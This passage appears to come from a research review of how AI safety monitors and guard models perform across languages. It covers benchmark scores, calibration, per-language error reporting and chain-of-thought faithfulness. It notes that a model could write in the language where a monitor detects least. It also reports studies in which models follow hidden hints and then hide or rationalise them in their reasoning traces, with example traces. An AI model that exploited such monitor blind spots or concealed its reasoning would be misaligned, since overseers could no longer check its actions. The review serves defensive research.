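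Translation alone does not account for differences in what people find harmful. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, had a model rewrite examples that refer to a particular culture so that they would fit the target culture, and then translated the dataset into eight languages. They also translated each example back into English and discarded it if a guard's verdict had changed. These are the average F1 scores across several benchmarks in nine languages:

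| Guard | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Earlier guard with English safety training | 64.2 |
| Trained on plain translations | 81.7 |
| With cultural rewriting added | 82.8 |
| With adversarial examples and stricter filtering added | 84.2 |

All four use the same base model. Most of the improvement came with the translated examples, and cultural rewriting added about one point. The rewriting could matter more for harms specific to one place, but it started from English examples and a fixed list of harms, so it may have missed some of these local harms.

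### Languages left out of training

Translated datasets cover only a small share of the world's languages, so a guard model has to apply what it learned from them to the rest. Joshi and colleagues varied the number of languages in CultureGuard's training and tested each version on prompts in 17 languages. The average score rose from 79.1 with two training languages to 84.3 with four, but only to 85.3 with twelve. The 17 test languages included the training languages, and those that no version had trained on, such as Czech, Danish and Finnish, have plenty of text on the web. In UbuntuGuard's African languages, CultureGuard lost about 17 points.

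Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, designed a guard model so that safety training in some languages would carry over to others. They started from XLM-R, a small model trained on text in 100 languages, and sorted those languages into eight groups by how similarly XLM-R represents them. They then gave it safety training in 13 languages, one or two from each group, and tested it in 11 low-resource languages left out of that training. Over six benchmarks, the larger version of CREST averaged 86.3 in English and between 82.6 (Icelandic) and 86.3 (Javanese) in the 11 low-resource languages, including 83.9 in Hausa.

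Training in the target language made little difference. A version trained only on Hindi scored 86.1 in Sindhi, and one trained on Sindhi scored 85.6. Training on a related language did help. On a sample of Indian languages, the version trained on Hindi averaged 86.3, and one trained on Chinese averaged 82.7.

These results look much better than UbuntuGuard's, perhaps because the tasks differ. A guard can recognise a request for bomb-making instructions from a few words, but it has to follow a whole conversation to notice that an agent has quietly broken a rule. A monitor will often face the harder task. CREST's tests in the 11 languages were also machine translations, like its training data, and tests that native speakers have checked are a better guide. On a dataset of naturally collected text about cultural harms, the larger version scored only 56.8, which Bansal and Mishra take as evidence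 of the gap between translated and natural text.

Qwen3Guard's results on RTP-LX, a set of hand-translated toxic prompts, show more clearly how model size affects performance across languages. Its 0.6B and 8B versions score 90.2 and 92.1 in English, but average 72.2 and 83.9 across 30 languages, most of which have little safety training data. The gap between the two models therefore grows from about two points to nearly twelve. As with the Qwen models in UbuntuGuard, testing only in English would hide most of this gap.

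RTP-LX also helps to distinguish failures to understand a language from failures to judge toxicity. WildGuard, which has English safety training, falls from 93.9 in English to 37.5 in the same 30 languages, which suggests that it reads them poorly. Llama Guard 3 scores 50.0 in English and 46.0 in the other languages. Because it does badly even in English, the more likely cause is a different definition of toxicity.

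The choice of threshold also matters more in the less familiar languages. Qwen3Guard can label a text "controversial" instead of safe or unsafe, and the developer decides how to treat that label. The scores above count it as unsafe. Counting it as safe lowers the 8B version's score by 17 points in English and by 40 points, to 43.9, in the 30 other languages. In those languages the model must have labelled a large share of the toxic prompts only "controversial". A developer who chose this more permissive setting based on English results would lose much more detection in the other languages. But the stricter setting isn't always better. In tests from *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), a report on a newer guard model, the permissive setting averaged 87.1 and the strict one 78.9.

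### A newer guard for 133 languages

Li and colleagues also trained their own guards on translated examples in 133 languages. The largest, with 9 billion parameters, caught 99.5% of harmful agent responses, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. Judging by how the researchers assigned the translations, about a sixth of the test was in the 120 languages with the least text. Even if every miss was in those languages, the guard would have caught about 97% of the harmful responses in them. But it could fail completely in two or three of those languages without changing the overall detection rate.

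This test was probably easier than real use. The same team built the training data and the test in nearly the same way, and discarded translations when another model's label no longer matched the original label. That will have removed some bad translations, but probably also some text that models find hard to read. Li and colleagues warn that their scores may be inflated and that the guards may do worse in low-resource languages.

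Another test used translated requests adapted from five outside benchmarks. The largest guard caught 98% of the harmful requests but also flagged about a third of the harmless ones. Its F1 score was still 91.3 because two thirds of the requests in this test were harmful. Harmless requests from security benchmarks probably look more suspicious than ordinary ones, so the false-alarm rate in everyday use could be much lower.

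## What error rates by language show

A developer running a monitor can see how many outputs it flags in each language, but not how many harmful ones it misses. Suppose it flags 2% of English outputs and 0.5% of Hausa ones. Harmful outputs may be rarer in Hausa, or the monitor may be too weak in Hausa to detect many of them.

The number of flags can't settle this, because it depends mostly on harmless text. If a share *h* of outputs is harmful, then

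share flagged = *h* × detection rate + (1 − *h*) × false-alarm rate

Suppose 10 of 10,000 Hausa outputs are harmful and the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It will flag about 59 outputs in total if it catches nine of the harmful ones, and about 51 if it catches only one. Ordinary variation from week to week could easily hide that difference. To find out how well the monitor detects harmful Hausa outputs, the developer has to test it on Hausa texts already known to be harmful or harmless.

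### What a separate threshold can fix

Here are invented scores for ten outputs in English and in two other languages, with a threshold of 45 in all three:

| | English | Language X | Language Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of harmful outputs | 80, 70, 60, 50, 30 | 100, 90, 80, 70, 50 | 70, 55, 40, 25, 10 |
| Scores of harmless outputs | 40, 20, 15, 10, 5 | 60, 40, 35, 30, 25 | 60, 50, 35, 20, 5 |
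| Detection rate | 80% | 100% | 40% |
| False-alarm rate | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| AUC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.60 |

In language X, the monitor ranks the outputs exactly as it does in English but scores each one 20 points higher. This is a *calibration* error, meaning that the same score indicates a different level of risk in each language. Raising the threshold for X to 65 restores the English error rates.

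No threshold works in language Y because the scores of harmful and harmless outputs overlap almost completely. A threshold of 65 removes the false alarms but catches only one harmful output in five. A threshold of 25 catches four in five but also flags three of the five harmless outputs. The developer needs a monitor that reads Y better, or a way to avoid relying on the monitor in Y.

Real models seem to have both faults at once. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models that return a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as whether a request is harmful. An application accepts the most likely answer if its probability is above a threshold, and otherwise passes the case on. For each model, they chose a threshold at which 95% of the accepted answers were correct in English. With the same threshold and the same items in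 Tamil, 90% of the accepted answers were correct, so the error rate had doubled. The models' accuracy had fallen by 7.8 points, but their confidence had fallen by only 5.0.

Setting a new threshold for each language restored most of the accuracy. With 500 labelled items per language, 94.9% of accepted answers were correct, and with only 50 items, 93.7% were. But the models separated their right answers from their wrong ones less well in Tamil, and a new threshold can't change that. To get back to 95%, they had to leave 40% of the Tamil items unanswered, compared with 15% of the English ones. For a monitor, that would mean people reviewing much more text, in a language few of them may know.

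These figures measure the accuracy of accepted answers over many tasks, so they aren't detection rates, and the differences between tasks are more useful here. The models could tell what a text was about almost as well in other languages as in English, but their accuracy on human-translated toxicity items fell by 37 points in Swahili and 20 in Thai. A monitor may therefore summarise a Swahili email correctly and still not notice that something is wrong with it.

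Losses in Tamil also depended heavily on the underlying model. All eight models built on Qwen3.8 lost between 13.6 and 17.8 points, while the other 17 lost between 2.9 and 5.7. In German and Spanish, the two groups hardly differed.

### Five systems compared with native speakers

A low score in a language might only mean that the test was hard. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) dealt with this by comparing five open systems with native speakers who labelled the same texts. The systems were a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard, and PolyGuard.

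The texts came from two public collections of short test statements in eleven languages, which native speakers had written or checked. The harmful ones express hatred of a group without using slurs or insults. The harmless ones, called contrast cases, look like hate speech. They include statements that quote a hateful remark to condemn it or use a swear word only for emphasis. A system that reacts to particular words will tend to misclassify both the harmful and the harmless statements.

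Sabadin and colleagues measured the systems by AUC and the native speakers by *balanced accuracy*, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless cases correctly let through. For yes-or-no verdicts the two measures are the same. These are the results for the three guard models in five of the languages:

| Language | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard 7B | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
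| English | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| German | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| French | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Arabic | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Romanised Hindi | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than the native speakers. Three of the four exceptions were in French, where the systems had an easier standard to meet because the native speakers had labelled 55% of the harmless contrast cases as hateful.

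Larger guard models did much better in most languages. In the nine languages other than Arabic and Hindi, the average AUC rose from 0.65 for the small Qwen3Guard to 0.81 for both the 8B version and PolyGuard. In Arabic and Hindi, the average barely changed and stayed close to chance, although PolyGuard's training data included both languages.

The Hindi statements were in Latin letters, as much informal Hindi online is, rather than in Devanagari, the usual script. The guard models might do far better on Hindi in Devanagari, so a test of Hindi has to specify the script. The errors on Arabic are harder to explain, because those statements were in Arabic script and the web has plenty of Arabic text. The cases in different languages were not translations of one another, so the Arabic ones may have been unusually difficult for machines, though native speakers handled them well enough.

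The Hindi results also show that a single error rate can mislead. The 8B version of Qwen3Guard flagged 19.9% of the harmless Hindi statements, its lowest false-alarm rate in any language, but it caught only 22.9% of the hateful ones, compared with 91.4% in English. It flagged about a fifth of everything, much as it would have by picking statements at random. Someone who checked only false alarms would conclude that it treats Hindi speakers best. The word list raised no false alarms in Hindi because its Hindi entries were in Devanagari, so it flagged no statements, hateful or harmless.

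A monitor that understands a language poorly can still flag a lot of text in it, so the number of alarms isn't evidence of how well it understands the language. PolyGuard flagged 69.0% of the harmless Arabic statements, more than in any other language, and also missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi.

These numbers may not apply directly to monitoring. Guard models are built to judge requests to an AI model, but here they judged hate speech. The statements follow templates, and only about 20 templates in each language express implicit hate. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, so they have an interest in showing that word-based detection fails. However, they released their code and the verdict on every case.

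They propose looking instead for harmful behaviour, such as asking for secrecy, demanding money or isolating someone, because people do these things in every language, though the words differ. One example is a message asking a 13-year-old not to tell their mother about "our chats", which is alarming from an unknown adult but harmless from a sibling planning a surprise present. They hypothesise that systems trained to recognise such behaviour would separate harmful from harmless text well in each language, and that their performance would vary less between languages.

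Sabadin and colleagues did not test this, and the test sets it would need don't yet exist. The failure of five existing systems isn't evidence that a different kind would succeed. The idea is still relevant to monitors because they mostly look for behaviour, such as hiding a change or misleading a user, and rarely for offensive words. But a monitor would still have to understand the language to recognise the behaviour, so better definitions of harm could reduce the language gap without closing it.

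### Consistent verdicts and correct ones

If it is hard to find people to label texts in each language, a developer could instead give the monitor the same text in several languages and see whether its verdict changes. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Fu and Liu, 2025) tested five AI judges this way in 25 languages. The judges decided whether answers, translations, summaries and replies were correct, and graded them from 1 to 5.

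The researchers measured consistency with *Fleiss' kappa*, treating the verdicts in each language as if they came from a separate person:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means the verdicts always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than by chance. Fu and Liu report an average of about 0.3, though the results they list average closer to 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for grades. Consistency was worst in low-resource languages, and larger models were not reliably more consistent. Asking GPT-4o to explain its grades raised kappa from 0.25 to 0.32 on one dataset.

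Low kappa can make a judge look worse than it is. On a set of reading questions, GPT-3.5 had a kappa of only 0.14 but was right 97.67% of the time. Every answer in the test was correct, so the judge said "correct" almost every time, and two languages would agree on 95.45% of the answers by chance. The kappa implies that they actually agreed on about 96.09%:

κ = (0.9609 − 0.9545) / (1 − 0.9545) = 0.14

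The verdicts for any two languages differed on only about one answer in 25. Kappa was low because the few mistakes fell on different answers in different languages.

High consistency can be just as misleading, because a judge that makes the same mistakes in every language has a kappa of 1. The test also used only correct answers, so a judge that approved everything would have been 100% accurate. Applied to a monitor, such a test would measure false alarms but would not measure detection, and the monitor's developer needs to know both.

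*When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) corrected this by using equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Newer judges were fairly accurate but still inconsistent. On a test of cause and effect, GPT-4.1 was right 82.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 85.5% of the time, but both had a kappa of only 0.18.

Fu and Lu then tried to use these disagreements to improve the judge's verdicts. The judge translates an item into several languages, judges each version separately, and then judges again after seeing its conflicting verdicts and the reasons it gave for them. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to 85.4% and its kappa to 0.27, with similar gains for Claude. In a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, further rounds kept making the verdicts more consistent, but accuracy fell after the third round as more of the verdicts agreed on wrong answers.

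Taking a majority vote across languages lowered the small model's accuracy on the cause-and-effect test from 58.6% to 49.0%, probably because weak verdicts in some languages outvoted better ones. A developer could still use disagreement between languages to decide which texts need a closer look. About 18% of verdicts changed on review when they conflicted across languages, compared with 5.7% when they mostly agreed.

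Other work on AI judges mainly tests how they compare two answers. *Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) found that presenting the same pair in Chinese, or in a mixture of Chinese and English, reversed 10.7% to 14.4% of judges' preferences. All four judges were most accurate in English, but they did not systematically favour English answers. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), most judges favoured English answers even when they were wrong. A monitor that scores one output at a time would be less exposed to this bias, but the bias could still matter if the developer reviews only the highest-scoring outputs across all languages.

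Researchers often trust AI judges in languages where nobody has checked them. Of the 33 papers in the review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, 23 compared the judge with people or with known answers in at least one language, sometimes only English. One paper presented a dialogue judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English. Eight papers made no such comparison, including three that used AI judges on text in low-resource languages.

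### Separating the monitor, the language and the test item

A poor detection rate in Swahili could have several causes. The monitor may be weak in every language, Swahili may be hard for all monitors, this monitor may be unusually bad at Swahili, or some test items may be badly translated. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) separated causes like these for a different task, refusing harmful requests. They used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that uses the same set of answers to estimate both how able the students are and how hard the questions are.

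They gave 315 requests in ten languages to 16 models, most of them at several settings for how random the output is, which made 61 configurations. In their model, the probability that configuration *j* responds safely to request *i* in language *L* is

P(safe) = σ(α<sub>i</sub> [(θ<sub>j</sub> + δ<sub>jL</sub>) − (β<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>L</sub> + τ<sub>iL</sub>)])

The function σ turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% for 0, 88% for 2 and 12% for −2. The other terms are:

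| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ<sub>j</sub> | How safely the configuration responds in general |
| δ<sub>jL</sub> | How much better or worse it does in this language |
| β<sub>i</sub> | How hard the request is to handle safely in English |
| γ<sub>L</sub> | How much harder this language is for every configuration |
| τ<sub>iL</sub> | How much harder this particular request is in this language |
| α<sub>i</sub> | How sharply the request separates safer configurations from less safe ones |

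In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero, so a hypothetical configuration with θ = 2 has a σ(2), or 88%, chance of responding safely to a request with β = 0 and α = 1. In Swahili, with δ = −0.5, γ = 0.5 and τ = 0, the chance is σ(1), or 73%. If something is also wrong with the Swahili version of that request, so that τ = 3, the chance falls to σ(−2), or 12%.

The data alone can't determine all of these values, because adding 1 to γ for Swahili and subtracting 1 from τ for every Swahili request would leave all the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and kept their τ close to zero. They also assumed that τ is small for most other requests unless the data clearly show otherwise.

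A large τ can result from a faulty test item. The highest values were for a request about hot-wiring a car, which was mistranslated into Bengali as a request about warming one up. Models that answered this harmless question may have been marked unsafe. Such errors explain some of the extreme cases, but translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the overall variation in τ.

In 22 of the 61 configurations, models were less safe in English than in low-resource languages. These included all 16 Grok configurations, which together gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of the requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. A model can seem safe in Bengali because it didn't understand the request, just as a monitor can report nothing because it didn't understand the text. Zhang and colleagues found signs that the model hadn't understood in only 2.2% of the Grok responses they checked, too few to explain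 the difference.

The 22 configurations are evidence about refusals, not monitors, and a monitor could be weakest in a language where the monitored model refuses most reliably. Still, they are a reason not to assume that English is always the safest language. Another reason is that CultureGuard missed most violations in English in UbuntuGuard.

The method applies to monitors better than the results do. A developer could replace "safe response" with "correct verdict" and fit the model separately to harmful and harmless texts, since a monitor that flags everything would get a perfect score on the harmful texts. If δ is very low for one monitor in Swahili, switching to another monitor may solve the problem. If γ is high, all the candidates do poorly and switching will help little. If τ is high for a few items, someone who speaks Swahili should check them. But estimating so many terms requires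 results from many monitors, so a developer choosing between two or three will have to rely mostly on simple error rates.

### What to report for each language

A useful report on a monitor would give the following for each language, and separately for each script in which the monitored model might write it:

- the detection rate and false-alarm rate at the threshold the developer will actually use, with the number of cases behind each and a confidence interval
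- the AUC, alongside the accuracy of native speakers on the same cases
- who wrote, translated and labelled the test texts
- results for texts that mix languages, if the monitored model writes them

The lowest detection rate for any language should be as prominent as the average, because a model that can choose its language may use only the one in which the monitor detects the least. If the developer sets a separate threshold for each language, it should test the thresholds on cases that it didn't use to choose them.

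The way test questions are translated can change the result considerably. Du and colleagues gave models the same reasoning questions in English, in human translations and in translations by an AI model. The models answered 91.2% of the questions correctly in English, 87.1% in the AI translations and 81.2% in the human ones. Testing only with the AI translations would have hidden more than half of the drop in accuracy from English.

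Small tests are also easy to misread. Sabadin and colleagues recommend the *Wilson interval*, a confidence interval that still works when an error rate is close to zero. By that method, a monitor that catches all 20 harmful texts in a test could still miss up to 16% of such texts in general. If it catches all 200 in a larger test, the upper limit falls to about 2%.

Comparing the best and worst languages exaggerates the difference between them, because chance alone will make some languages score better than others. If a monitor had a true error rate of 10% in each of ten languages and was tested on 100 cases in each, the expected gap between best and worst would be 9.2 points. Sabadin and colleagues suggest shuffling the results among the languages many times to see how large a gap arises by chance. For the 8B version of Qwen3Guard, the gap in the share of hate it missed was 68.6 points,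 against 23.5 expected by chance, so its miss rate clearly did differ between languages.

By one estimate, about 200 cases per language are enough to detect an error rate of 20% in one language when the rate in the others is 10%, and about 800 are enough to detect a rate of 15%. A monitor's false-alarm rate needs to be much lower than 10%, and measuring such a low rate takes more harmless cases. Two false alarms in 200 harmless cases would be a rate of 1%, but the Wilson interval runs from 0.3% to 3.6%, and the upper end would mean about twelve times as many false alarms to review as the lower end.

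Finding enough harmful texts may be the hardest part of measuring a monitor's error rate in a low-resource language. *BabelJudge* (2026) does without human labels by taking a good response in each language, deliberately damaging a copy, and checking whether the judge picks the original. A developer could similarly make test cases for a monitor by inserting a known violation into a harmless text. Someone who speaks the language would still need to check a sample, because awkward wording in the inserted sentence could make the violation easier to detect.

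## What reasoning written in other languages tells a monitor

A good translation lets the monitor read a reasoning trace, but it can't make the trace faithful to how the model reached its answer. Suppose an agent has to choose a supplier, and one of its files contains a note recommending supplier C. The agent follows the note, but its trace, written in Hausa, mentions only C's low prices and quick delivery, so even a perfect translation would leave out the note.

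Researchers test faithfulness in two main ways. Some alter the trace and check whether the answer changes, which measures the model's *reliance* on the trace. Others add something to the prompt to influence the answer and check whether the trace reveals it, which measures *disclosure*.

### A test with misleading hints

Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Across Typologically Diverse Languages*, tested disclosure in 13 languages with 16 models. They gave the models multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was A, and added either a simple hint, which pointed to C directly, or a complex one. The complex hint told the model to use the mapping A=0, B=1, C=2, D=3, and said that the correct answer was the letter for (K + Q) mod 4, the remainder after dividing K + Q by 4. The prompt didn't define K or Q, but if the mapping continues along the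 alphabet, K is 10 and Q is 16, so their sum, 26, leaves a remainder of 2, which gives C.

The researchers then looked only at the answers that followed the hint. They counted a trace as unfaithful if it hid, distorted or rationalised the hint's influence, and on average 95.9% of the traces did.

This rate covers only answers that followed the hint, so it doesn't measure how often hints mislead models. If a model followed the hint in 50 of 1,000 answers and 48 of those traces were unfaithful, the rate would be 96%, although the problem affected fewer than 5% of all answers. The traces counted as unfaithful also include some that discuss the hint openly. Onyame and colleagues attribute 67% of the failures to invented procedures, where the model mentions the hint but picks or adjusts its steps to reach C.

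### Deception or obedience

The measure that Onyame and colleagues call a deception rate may count cases where the model was just following instructions, because the hint was part of the prompt and the complex version was worded as an instruction.

In one published trace, Qwen3-32B ranks five chemicals correctly and arrives at A. It then turns to the instruction, writes that the prompt doesn't define K or Q, sets both to 1 for flimsy reasons, and gets C. The researchers treat this as deceptive because the model made up the values to fit the hint. But the trace still shows that the chemical ranking led to A and that the instruction changed the answer, which is what a monitor would need to know.

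Obedience doesn't explain everything, though. On another question, Claude Haiku 4.5 tried four readings of K and Q. Two gave C, one gave A and one gave D. It dismissed the A and the D because they didn't fit, then presented the two Cs as converging evidence. Following instructions didn't require making a weak argument look strong. In a third trace, gpt-oss-120b worked out A, called the hint a "nonsense hidden instruction" that it should ignore, and then answered C. This trace is misleading, but a monitor that compared it with the final answer would find the contradiction.

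Researchers could separate the two explanations by putting the hint somewhere the model has no reason to obey it, such as on a web page it reads for a task. They could also tell the model to report any instruction that changed its answer, and see whether the rate falls.

Onyame and colleagues also tracked how probable each answer letter was inside the model as it wrote. Models often favoured the hinted answer within the first 15% of the text. In gpt-oss-120b, C tended to be the most probable answer early on when the hint was simple. With the complex hint, A could be more probable for a time before C overtook it. An early preference for C is also consistent with obedience, since a model can decide at once to follow a simple hint. Either way, the reasons given later in such a trace may have had little to do with the choice.

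### Whether the language made a difference

Onyame and colleagues conclude that monitoring is fragile when the language changes. That conclusion requires a clearly lower failure rate in English than in other languages. The average can't show whether English is lower, because the rate in any one of the 13 equally weighted languages could be as low as 47% if the other twelve were all at 100%. But the researchers also report that most combinations of model and language were close to the maximum, which leaves little room for English to be much better. They found the strongest failures in low-resource languages, but it is hard to compare languages using a test that nearly every model fails in nearly every language.

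Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that earlier studies, almost all in English, had already found this kind of failure, in which a trace can be disconnected from how a model reached its answer. The 95.9% figure is therefore better evidence of a general weakness in reasoning traces than of a weakness in particular languages.

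Language did affect which wrong answers the models gave. In low-resource languages, the complex hint generally moved fewer answers to C and more to B or D, which suggests that the models were worse at carrying out the procedure. With fewer answers moved to C, the unfaithfulness rates for those languages may also be based on fewer answers.

### Altering the trace in eight languages

Resck, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Reliance Hypothesis*, measured reliance instead of disclosure. Four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters wrote out their reasoning before answering up to 1,347 multiple-choice questions in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba. Professional translators prepared the questions, which were the same in every language. Half the subjects mainly require knowledge, such as medicine and world religions, and half mainly require reasoning,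 such as algebra and formal logic.

The researchers altered each trace and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer fell:

Δ log p = log(probability before) − log(probability after)

If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, for example, the log probability drops by log 3, or about 1.10. A bigger drop means the answer depended more on the trace. The researchers then estimated how the drop changes with each tenfold increase in the text available in a language. A negative estimate means models rely more on their traces in languages with less text.

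| Alteration | What the model gets | Knowledge questions | Reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Only the first third of the trace | −0.08 | 0.24 |
| Filler | A dot in place of every character | −0.15 | 0.08 |
| Mistake | The trace with one word replaced by its opposite | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| Paraphrase | The first three quarters reworded, with the model completing the rest | −0.22 | −0.03 |

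On knowledge questions, reliance was higher in languages with less text for every alteration except early answering, where the trend was not significant. For a one-word mistake, the slope was −0.16 per order of magnitude of text. Yoruba has nearly eight orders of magnitude less text than English, so this slope predicts a drop about 1.3 larger in Yoruba, close to the measured difference of 1.2. On reasoning questions, reliance did not rise significantly as the amount of text fell for any alteration.

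Resck and colleagues suggest that models rely on their reasoning when they can't recall the answer. A model that can recall a medical fact in English can ignore a mistake in its reasoning, but if it can't recall the fact in Yoruba, it relies on the reasoning and follows the mistake. A maths problem has to be worked out in any language, so the model's reliance on its reasoning depends less on how much training text the language has.

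On knowledge questions, the one-word mistake lowered the probability of the original answer by more than about 1% of its value for 4% of answers in English and 35% in Yoruba. That threshold is low, so many of these answers will have stayed the same. Among knowledge questions that a model had answered validly in both languages, the mistake changed only the Yoruba answer 80 times and only the English answer 9 times. For reasoning questions answered validly in both languages, the counts were 73 and 40.

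When the mistake shifted an answer to a knowledge question, the shift was about the same size in every language. More answers therefore depended on the trace in low-resource languages, but they depended on it no more heavily than the affected answers in other languages.

A developer can't find the answers that depend on their traces by looking for the ones the model is least sure of. Across the eight languages, models were less confident in those where they relied more on their traces, with a correlation of −0.97. But within a single language the correlation was −0.01, so an uncertain Yoruba answer was no more likely than a confident one to depend on its trace.

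### How far to trust the Yoruba result

The models produced a valid trace and answer for 97% of the English questions but only 35% of the Yoruba ones. The experiment left out the other outputs, which might have given different results, so the valid Yoruba traces may not be representative. A monitor would have to handle all of the model's outputs.

The alterations were also less precise in some languages. A second model was supposed to change exactly one word, and it did so 67% of the time in English but about half the time in Bengali and Swahili. A bigger edit can change more answers even if the model relies on its trace no more than before. When Resck and colleagues kept only the single-word edits, the difference between knowledge and reasoning questions fell to about half its size and was no longer statistically significant. The same happened when they left out results based on fewer than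 30 traces, and when they left out the two models with the fewest valid answers in low-resource languages. The filler test, which needs no second model, gave the most robust results.

Much of the result also depends on Swahili and Yoruba, which account for most of the range in available text. They differ from English in grammar and culture too, and the questions are largely about Western subjects. Models may rely on their traces in Yoruba partly because the questions are about unfamiliar places.

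Resck and colleagues conclude that monitoring reasoning may be most informative in lower-resource languages. Developers most need this benefit for languages in the language gap, but it is probably smallest there. The monitored model works well in those languages, and the extra reliance on the trace appears where a model knows little. A frontier model that knows as much in Swahili as a small model knows in English may rely on its Swahili trace no more than the small model relies on its English one. Many harmful tasks also involve planning, which is closer to the reasoning questions, where a language having less text made no consistent difference to reliance.

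### Wrong numbers in maths problems

Zhao and colleagues used 250 primary-school maths problems in 11 languages to test how much models rely on their reasoning traces. Because models often reason in English by default, they started each trace with a sentence in the language of the question, which usually kept the model reasoning in that language. They then changed a number in the last sentence of the trace and checked whether the model gave the wrong number as its answer. These are the shares of answers that gave the wrong number, for six of the eight models. The R1 models are smaller models trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

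| Model | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 56% | 57% | 71% | 59% | 53% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 26% | 50% | 54% | 62% | 59% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 12% | 43% | 59% | 61% | 60% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 52% | 48% | 63% | 44% | 33% |
| R1-Llama-70B | 24% | 26% | 7% | 56% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models rely more on their reasoning traces in other languages than in English. The three larger R1 models mostly fit that pattern, apart from the 70B model's 7% in Chinese. The 7B and 8B models don't, since their English figures are in the middle of the range.

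This may explain why Resck and colleagues found no such effect on reasoning questions. Their models were also small, and their maths questions went up to college level, so the models had to work out the answer in every language. A 32B model can probably solve many primary-school problems without its trace in English, but not in Thai. Across the three R1-Qwen models, the English share falls from 56% to 12% as size increases, while the Thai and Swahili shares hardly change.

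Accuracy is a less dependable measure of reliance, because a model that solves few problems has little accuracy to lose. R1-Qwen-7B solved only about 5% of the Swahili problems before the number was changed. The change lowered its accuracy by 74 points in English and only 3 in Swahili, but the model repeated the wrong number almost as often in Swahili as in English.

Qwen3-32B almost never repeated the wrong number. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the problems were in its training data and that it had memorized the answers. Memorization can't be the whole explanation, because removing the last third of the trace reduced its accuracy in English by 86%. Perhaps it corrected the changed number using the earlier steps, which were still right. If so, ignoring an obvious error doesn't show that a model ignores its trace.

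A trace can also determine the answer even when it is full of mistakes. When the researchers gave R1-Qwen-14B the traces it had written for the Telugu versions of the problems, its accuracy on the Chinese versions fell from 87% to 40%. With traces from the Chinese versions, its accuracy on the Telugu versions was 87%. A monitor reading the Telugu traces might learn a lot about why the model answered as it did, but it would have to follow very poor reasoning.

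### Comparing the trace with the model's internal state

Zoumpoulidi, Xiros and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *More Capable, Less Faithful*, used maths problems in English, French and Greek, many of them unsolvable because information was missing or contradictory. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's internal state whether a problem is solvable. An AI judge read the model's trace and decided whether the model treated the problem as solvable. The researchers measured the faithfulness of the traces by how often the probe and the judge agreed.

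For Qwen3-4B, they agreed 69.1% of the time in English and 72.8% in both French and Greek. For Llama-3.1-8B, agreement was higher in English (54.4%) than in Greek (49.8%). These differences are small, and the probes were less accurate in Greek than in English. The judge also had to read the Greek traces, and if it misread some of them, its mistakes would look like unfaithfulness in the model. People checked 100 of the judge's verdicts and mostly agreed with them, but a sample that size could miss a modest difference between languages.

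### Reliance without disclosure

A model can rely heavily on its trace without disclosing a hint there, because the hint can influence the answer through the trace. In the supplier example, the note leads the agent to write a case for C and then choose C because of that case. If a researcher changed "low prices" to "high prices" in the trace, the agent might choose another supplier, which would show that it relies on the trace, even though the note is never mentioned there. Resck and colleagues make the same point about Onyame and colleagues' results, but they say the hints go unmentioned in nearly all traces, overlooking the many in which the model mentions a hint and then misuses it.

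Reliance helps a monitor even without disclosure. If an agent needs its trace to plan a harmful action, some of the plan has to appear in the text, and a monitor that can read the language may find it. Poor disclosure matters more when each step looks reasonable and only the motive is wrong. A developer should therefore test both reliance and disclosure in the languages its model uses, since a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the other.

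Traces may also become less informative in every language. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI concludes from two imperfect measures that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. The UK AI Security Institute reports, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, the institute still considers monitoring useful, but GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without written working that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model. If models rely on their traces mainly when they need them, traces in low-resource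 languages should also become less informative as models get better at those languages.

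## Identifying languages, normalising text and holding what stays unread

Some text that a monitor can't read, such as an English report stored in Base64, needs only decoding, not translation. Before the monitor scores an output, the developer's system can take four steps:

1. Decode any encoding it recognises.
2. Convert the characters to a standard form.
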